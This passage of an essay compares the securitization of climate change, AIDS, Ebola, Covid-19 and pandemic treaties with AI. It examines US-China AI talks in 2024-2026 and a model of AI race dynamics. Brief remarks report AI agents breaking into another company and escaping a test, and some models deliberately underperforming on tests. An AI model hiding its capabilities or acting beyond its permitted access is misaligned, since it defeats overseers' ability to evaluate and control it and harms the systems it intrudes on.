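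Mexico's foreign ministry saw a project by the British embassy and RUSI, a British think tank, as interference in Mexican security policy. The final report stayed unpublished for six months, until after a change of government. Mexican legislators who spoke of risks to individual people had more influence. In Turkey, the government's concern for energy supplies and economic growth acted as a rival securitization. *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* (McLaren and Corry, 2023) describes a similar argument, that climate measures, rather than climate change, threaten a society's survival.

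Four countries are too few to show that the security argument caused the policies. Germany already had a strong environmental movement and a Green party, so its officials may have welcomed an argument for what they wanted to do anyway. Von Lucke and colleagues acknowledge that Germany sped up its move to renewable energy mainly in response to the Fukushima nuclear accident. The American case is better evidence because the same argument succeeded with the Pentagon and failed in Congress.

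### Running out of time

Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace the failure to securitize climate change as a threat to humanity to the modern assumption that history will go on indefinitely, an explanation that doesn't depend on money or on the Council's powers. In their view, the system of sovereign states needs this assumption, and a warning that humanity might end contradicts it. A diplomat who fully accepted the warning would have to doubt whether that system could continue. Officials therefore tend to "eternalize" the danger, meaning they come to see it as something humanity can live with forever.

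They trace this in the talks on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate change from 1987 to 1992. The climate talks are a plausible example. In 1988, a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto warned that the effects of air pollution on the climate could be second only to nuclear war, and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Four years later, governments signed a climate convention that aimed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a safe level, but it set no binding cuts and no fixed date for reaching that level. The cost of cutting emissions could explain the lack of binding cuts equally well.

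If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, officials will resist even a well-supported warning that AI could end humanity, partly because it implies that there may be no future. They would find riskification easier to accept because it calls for lasting precautions, which make sense only if there is a future.

### AIDS, Ebola and Covid-19

The United States brought AIDS to the Security Council in January 2000, at a meeting that Vice President Al Gore chaired. Security Council Report (2007) compares this to Beckett's climate debate, because AIDS had also belonged to another field, public health. That July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1308, warning that the epidemic could endanger stability and security. The measures were modest and mostly concerned peacekeepers, who were to get prevention training and voluntary testing.

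Much more money followed. Governments and donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and a year later President George W. Bush promised $15 billion over five years. The security argument probably helped, but Bush presented his program as a work of mercy, and drug prices had fallen steeply.

In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), the international relations scholar Stefan Elbe argued that security language could bring more money for AIDS and win the attention of leaders who had neglected it as a health problem. But it could also shift the response from health workers and community groups to armies and intelligence agencies, which could override the rights of people with HIV. Governments might treat soldiers and officials first. Describing AIDS as a threat could also increase fear of people with the virus, a fear campaigners had spent years fighting.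 Elbe didn't reject security language altogether, but wanted its users to consider these dangers and present AIDS as more than a security problem.

The UN Security Council went furthest with Ebola. In September 2014, after the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had appealed for help, it unanimously declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution. The UN set up its first emergency health mission the next day, and the United States sent troops to Liberia. The affected governments' appeals made it far easier for other states to agree.

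Even so, within weeks of the Council asking states to lift travel restrictions, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries. Some of the help also came late. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that the 11 treatment units American soldiers had built in Liberia had treated only 28 Ebola patients, because the outbreak there was already shrinking when most of the units opened.

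Covid-19 was a much larger danger, and the Security Council was slower. The World Health Organization (WHO) called it a pandemic in March 2020, but the Council didn't pass Resolution 2532 until July 1. France and Tunisia had drafted the resolution, which called for a ceasefire in the world's wars to let aid through. The United States refused to mention WHO, which Trump accused of favoring China, and China insisted on mentioning it. As a compromise, the final text cited a General Assembly resolution that mentioned WHO, but most of the wars continued after the vote.

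Meanwhile, governments had closed schools, businesses and borders, and dozens had restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies. Covid-19 is therefore a strong case of many countries securitizing a threat nationally at the same time, with little joint action. Every government accepted that the threat was real, so disbelief can't explain the delay at the Council.

### Indonesia's viruses

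For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to WHO's laboratories, which used them to track the virus and help companies make vaccines. At the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than anywhere else. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. She objected that Indonesians supplied the virus but would probably be unable to buy the vaccine.

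In *Haggling over viruses* (2010), Elbe argues that securitization helped cause the dispute over Indonesia's virus samples. Rich countries feared a pandemic and stockpiled drugs and vaccines, so poorer countries expected to get none. That fear also made the samples valuable enough to bargain with, so a routine exchange between laboratories became a negotiation over national interests.

After four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Laboratories share viruses through WHO's network, and vaccine companies that receive them sign contracts. A company can, for example, promise to donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, or to reserve a share for poorer countries at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also help to pay for it.

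The contracts bind the companies, although the framework itself is not a treaty. It has never been tested in an influenza pandemic, because the last one was in 2009. A government that feared for its own population might still stop a company from exporting the vaccine.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

After Covid-19, WHO's members tried to extend this kind of exchange to other diseases. On May 20, 2025, they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, but postponed the most difficult part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* explains that countries can't begin to consider ratification until they have adopted the annex, so the agreement does not yet bind any of them.

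Under the global pandemic treaty, participating companies would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that the main dispute is over how openly to share data on new pathogens. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to be able to use it quickly. They point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists put the coronavirus genome in a public database, which let companies start on vaccines. Poorer countries remember that rich ones then bought enough vaccine for their populations several times over, and some poorer countries want a closed database whose users would have to register and sign contracts with WHO.

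Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. In September, they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Their latest meeting ended on November 13 without a final text, and they now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States, one of the largest vaccine producers, has left WHO, so a finished agreement would cover American companies only if they signed their own contracts.

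### Which lessons apply to AI

In most of these cases, attention and money came well before binding obligations. The UN set up its Ebola mission in a day, and the Global Fund began about 18 months after the AIDS resolution. Nearly seven years after Covid-19 appeared, the Pandemic Agreement has still not taken effect. Since 2023, governments have likewise held AI summits and set up testing institutes, but no treaty limits the most advanced systems.

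The International Health Regulations are an exception to this pattern. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments took only two years to agree on a new version, which obliges them to report dangerous outbreaks. They had been revising the regulations since 1995, so when SARS frightened them, they already had work to build on. Similarly, governments that want a duty to report AI incidents across borders should have a text ready before the next serious incident.

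Emergency measures also tend to end with the emergency. The UN closed its Ebola mission after ten months. Ending them is reasonable for an epidemic, because the outbreak ends, but it would be more dangerous for AI, because developers replace a system that caused an incident with a more capable one. Permanent organizations with their own budgets, such as the Global Fund, outlast the alarm that led to their creation. Britain's AI institute has already lasted through a change of government and name.

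The American climate case also suggests that convincing a defense ministry that AI is dangerous may lead the ministry to protect itself better but have little effect on what companies build. The American government's approach to AI looks rather similar, since it is willing to test models for cyberattacks but opposes binding rules.

Countries that supplied virus samples or promised restraint usually wanted something in return, and they will probably want something for cooperating on AI too. Indonesia could bargain because vaccine companies needed its samples. Most countries have nothing that AI developers need as badly, although the Netherlands makes the machines that produce advanced chips, and Gulf states have money and sites for data centers.

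Records of AI attacks could give more countries some leverage. If an AI agent breaks into a government's systems, that government has evidence that could help developers and other governments prevent the next attack. Sharing the evidence would expose weaknesses in its own defenses, so it might reasonably ask for better defensive software in exchange.

The benefits of AI are harder to share than vaccines. Donating vaccines also protects the donor, because reducing infections abroad reduces them at home, whereas a donated AI model could strengthen a rival or reach criminals. Governments could more safely offer medical applications, security tools or supervised access to a model, but countries that want to develop AI themselves may not accept these as a fair exchange.

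AI has far fewer leading producers than greenhouse gases do, which should make an agreement easier. In this respect, AI is more like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A few companies made most of them, and governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. At the 2007 climate debate, Slovakia's foreign minister cited the protocol as proof that states can act quickly once they agree on targets. China and India joined after richer countries had agreed to help pay for the change, another example of restraint in return for benefits.

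Companies could replace the gases restricted by the Montreal Protocol with other chemicals that did the same job, but nobody has a harmless substitute for superintelligence that would give a state the same power. Fossil fuels are valuable too, as Turkey's resistance shows, but a country that burns more coal doesn't gain the ability to disable its neighbor's defenses. Because AI has few producers, each can block an agreement, and the United States and China both regard AI as a strategic prize. The protocol's success could therefore be repeated with AI only if they come to see some particular kind of AI as useless or too dangerous to themselves.

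Another difficulty is that AI develops faster than states negotiate. Indonesia's dispute took more than four years to settle. In less time, AI went from GPT-4 to agents that broke into another company. An AI agreement that listed dangerous models or capabilities would be out of date before most countries had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol partly solves this problem by letting a two-thirds majority of its members tighten limits on gases it already covers, without a new ratification. Great powers would be reluctant to give other states such a vote over AI.

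Finally, governments acted on disease mostly after people had begun to die. Doctors can count the sick, and laboratories can identify a virus, though recognizing Ebola in West Africa took about three months. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents much faster, but by then the attack was over. Some AI models have also deliberately done worse on tests, which a virus can't do. Advocates of binding limits can't count on an accident that is bad enough to alarm governments and mild enough to recover from. The Hugging Face attack was arguably such an accident, but the main American response so far has been a voluntary accord.

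## Does security language help or harm cooperation?

The United States and China have reached a few small agreements on AI without waiting for a deadly accident, and they did so while American officials were describing China as a threat.

Security language could have made those agreements easier. Leaders pay attention to dangers to their country's survival, and only leaders can commit a government to much. Specialists from two rival states can compare software tests for years without either government promising anything. A warning about a common danger, such as terrorists with a capable model, also gives the two sides something to discuss besides their complaints about each other.

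Security language could also have made agreement harder by worsening the security dilemma and encouraging speed. Officials may classify test results that could help a rival avoid an accident.

### Enmity in a mathematical model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modeled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, and precautions slow it down. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

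In the simplest case, two teams both know the size of the leader's advantage, *d*, which is the level of precaution the leader could take and still beat a rival that took none. If the leader chooses precaution *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own precaution to just below *s* − *d*. The follower's expected payoff would then be about *s* − *d*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, so it stays behind only if *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*.

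With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can't raise its precaution above 0.2 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its precaution and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can take every precaution. A larger lead also lowers the chance of disaster, as Aschenbrenner would expect.

In the model, national securitization raises enmity because it makes a rival's victory look like the end of the nation, while humanity securitization lowers enmity because losing to a rival looks mild next to extinction. Security language could therefore push governments toward or away from cooperation, depending on whether the speaker wants to protect humanity or the nation. The model assumes that officials respond to language in this way and doesn't test whether they do.

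Armstrong and colleagues also complicate the objection to secrecy. They found that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and about their own. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows it could win the race by cutting a few precautions. Rival governments might therefore be wiser to share testing methods and news of accidents than details of how capable their best models are.

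### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. Both sides explained how they saw the risks and what they were doing about them. China also protested American restrictions on its AI industry. The same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

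The meeting produced no agreement, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office. Rivalry may have been the reason, since the Chinese delegates spent some of the meeting complaining about it. But a first meeting between mid-level officials might have produced nothing anyway.

The next contact was in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed on this despite strained relations. China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control that July because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

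The Lima statement supports the idea that security language can help cooperation. Nuclear war is about as securitized as a subject can be, and both leaders could picture the danger without a theory of superintelligence. But the promise was also easy to make. Biden's government had already forbidden its agencies to remove humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the leaders set up no way to check whether either side kept the promise.

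### AI joins the trade talks

The Trump administration took up the subject at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). The following week, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

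Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on September 20, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and national security staff had run the talks in Geneva, but in New York much more senior officials discussed AI in the same negotiations as tariffs.

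Although that setting suggests normal politics, Bessent used the language of security. He told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents and wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". He had also recently warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports both remarks. The warning is close to a textbook securitizing move, with the United States as the referent object and China as the threat, yet Bessent was also negotiating with China about shared dangers.

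Trump and Xi approved eight points of agreement on September 25. AI is the seventh in the version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI".

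### What the channel leaves open

The channel is supposed to let either government warn the other quickly about a serious incident, but neither published text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. Bessent's phrase "national security incidents" is narrower than the wording the two governments published, so an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers might fit the published wording but not his.

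If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, China's government would see it as an attack from the United States. In the Straits Times article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

The American official would first have to find out what had happened, which can take days, as it did for OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The September agreement does not require companies to tell their own government about such an event, so Washington might first hear of it from Beijing. The official could then say that the intrusion was an accident, but China would need evidence, such as the agent's logs. A company might not want to hand these over, and an intelligence agency might object to China seeing them.

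A direct line also helps only if both sides answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a direct line for years. A channel for discussing AI would face the same problem if Beijing refused calls as a form of protest.

The channel can still be useful even if it doesn't solve all of these problems. A warning that arrives within hours gives the other side time to disconnect a system, whatever that side believes about the cause. The channel is also a small step toward the incident-reporting duty that riskification would require.

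### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent explained the American position in a speech in New York on November 10. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports him saying that the United States and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences over AI, but that the dialogue could guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would take the dialogue well beyond a hotline.

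Six days later, the Commerce Department released the rule on rented chips that Bessent's department had helped write. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

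The meeting produced little else on AI that either government put in writing. According to the Chinese summary described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the two sides promised closer cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship. Bessent, describing the unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions, added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

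This would cover far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) points out that he did not explain whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

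The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, again as part of the trade consultations. Neither side seems to have announced results by early December.

### Cooperation between declared rivals

Describing a country as a threat does not necessarily prevent cooperation with it, as the incident channel shows. American officials expressed or acted on their rivalry with China around every one of these contacts.

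| | Who led | Result on AI | American rivalry at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Diplomats and security officials | An exchange of views | New tariffs the same day |
| Lima, November 2024 | The presidents | Human control of nuclear weapons | New controls on memory chips two weeks later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents | A promise to open a dialogue | Bessent credited the talks to America's lead |
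| Washington, September 2026 | The presidents, after Bessent and He | A dialogue and an incident channel | Trump refused to slow down |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The presidents | A promise of more cooperation, and an unwritten understanding on military AI | New limits on rented chips three days earlier |

Rivalry was present throughout, so it can't explain why the Geneva meeting produced nothing while the Washington meeting produced a channel. The participants' rank is a more likely explanation, since every agreement came from a meeting of presidents. Security language may have helped put AI on the presidents' agenda, but so might the money at stake.

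The channel is a weaker challenge to Sears than it first appears. His theory concerns restraint, which requires a state to give up some of its power, whereas a hotline requires it to give up almost nothing. Rivals also need a hotline more than friends do. If a Canadian company's agent broke into an American power company, few people in Washington would suspect Canada of starting a war. Fear of a rival can therefore lead states to want this kind of agreement while making limits on AI harder to reach.

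The United States and China have done something like this before. In September 2015, while the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking of American companies, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also agreed to set up a hotline on cybercrime. Such hacking by China seemed to decline for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. American pressure didn't prevent the agreement and may have produced it, but it didn't make it last.

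After the September 2026 summit, Trump told reporters that the United States led China in AI by at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The American trade representative said that export controls had not been part of the AI discussion. The two governments could agree to warn each other because they had set aside what each may build and buy.

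### Other reasons for the agreement

The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain why the US and China decided to talk. Trump and Xi agreed in May to open a dialogue, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On July 21, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) was already describing the plan for the autumn, only a day after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents.

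The incidents may have influenced what the negotiators discussed. In May, Bessent talked about best practices and keeping models from non-state actors. By September, the United States was proposing a way to report incidents, as one would expect after agents had escaped over the summer. But hotlines are a standard idea in talks between rivals, so the negotiators might have arrived at one anyway.

Expectations about new models fit the timing better. Bessent said in May that he expected a "step-function jump" in the next releases from Google and OpenAI. A government that expects much more capable models has a reason to talk before anything goes wrong, whether it describes them as a danger or an opportunity.

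The general thaw between the two countries probably mattered at least as much. They had agreed on a trade truce in October 2025, and the September summit extended it by two months, to January 10, 2027. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and saw Trump as its best option. On this account, China talked about AI safety partly to stay on good terms with the president who decides on chip exports.

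Military contacts grew in the same months. Defense officials held talks on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, and naval officials met in Shanghai later that month to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Encounters between ships and aircraft have little to do with loss of control over AI. If the two governments were setting up safeguards against all kinds of accidents, the AI channel may not need a separate explanation.

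Officials and commentators explained the talks in ways that flattered their own countries. Bessent said in May that the talks were possible because "we are in the lead", and doubted they would be happening if China were as far ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives Bessent's version some support, because whoever is ahead can be more cautious. But Trump believed in the same lead and used it as a reason to share less. A lead may make it easier to begin talks without making a government more willing to make concessions.

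### A network without China

While the United States and China struggled to hold a second meeting, a group made up mostly of American allies cooperated in much more detail. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union.

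The institutes mainly shared methods. Before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts led a joint test of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in different languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. They wanted to learn why laboratories get different results from the same test. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

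None of this required anyone to reveal a secret, because the model was public and the chosen subjects had little to do with weapons or loss of control. Even close allies found it easiest to start with questions that no intelligence agency would want to classify.

Cooperation was also easier in the network because its members didn't regard one another as enemies. The incident channel does include the rival whose reaction could turn an accident into a crisis, but it gives the two governments almost no technical work to do together. If Bessent's promised exchange of testing methods takes place, the simple tests of academic knowledge and of whether models invent facts would probably be a more realistic start than tests for cyberattacks. Neither side would learn much about the other's weapons from the simple tests.

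The network continued after the American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Its members ran another joint exercise that year, this one on AI agents. In December they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", and the Trump administration, which rejected global governance of AI, could still take part.

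Technical cooperation can evidently continue after a change of vocabulary, and a duller name may have helped to protect it. But these governments had worked together on science and intelligence for decades, and their institutes might have kept cooperating under any name. The network's survival is therefore weak evidence of how language would affect cooperation between enemies.

### Experiments and games

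Researchers need experiments that randomly assign who reads which words to isolate the effect of language, because too much else was happening during these talks to separate it out from the historical record.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). All participants in the experiment read that leading analysts said an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Everyone else also read one of three short news articles, arguing for staying ahead of China, warning of the dangers of an arms race, or appealing to the common good of humanity. Participants then said how strongly they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid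 the dangers of a race.

Zhang and Dafoe had expected people to see these as competing policies, but on average participants agreed with both. Most of the articles made little difference, but the warning about an arms race reduced agreement with military investment by about a quarter. The appeal to common humanity had no clear effect on either answer.

The results fit poorly with the views of both the advocates of humanity securitization and their critics. The danger of the race influenced people, not the idea of a shared humanity, and the article about staying ahead of China didn't noticeably turn people against cooperation. Because all the participants had read about an arms race, the experiment can't show the effect of merely mentioning one. The participants were also members of the public answering questions four years before ChatGPT, and reading a single news article is much less exposure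 than hearing years of speeches.

Strategy games come closer to the decisions that governments face. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI. Players act as governments and AI companies and decide what to build, whom to spy on and whether to make agreements. The researchers report that races tended to destabilize the simulated world, and that avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but had trouble making them robust.

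Those patterns resemble 2026 in some ways, but they are weak evidence of cause. The researchers relied on facilitators' observations and did not randomly assign which groups heard security language. The game's designers also decided how dangerous a race would be, so a bad outcome partly reflects their assumptions. A simulation like this is more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing whether security language causes a race.

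Zhang and Dafoe's experiment is therefore the best evidence that words alone can change opinions, but it provides no direct evidence about negotiators. The sequence of talks is better evidence about governments. It rules out the claim that rivalry language always prevents agreement, though it can't show whether the language helped, hurt or made no difference. The games rank next, and the mathematical model provides a mechanism but no observations. Officials' explanations are the weakest evidence because Bessent and his Chinese counterparts were still negotiating when they gave them.

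Researchers would learn more if the language changed while the rest of the relationship stayed much the same, but that seems unlikely soon. The trade truce expires in January. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect this to limit what Trump can deliver. If the AI dialogue stalls in 2027, there will again be several possible reasons.
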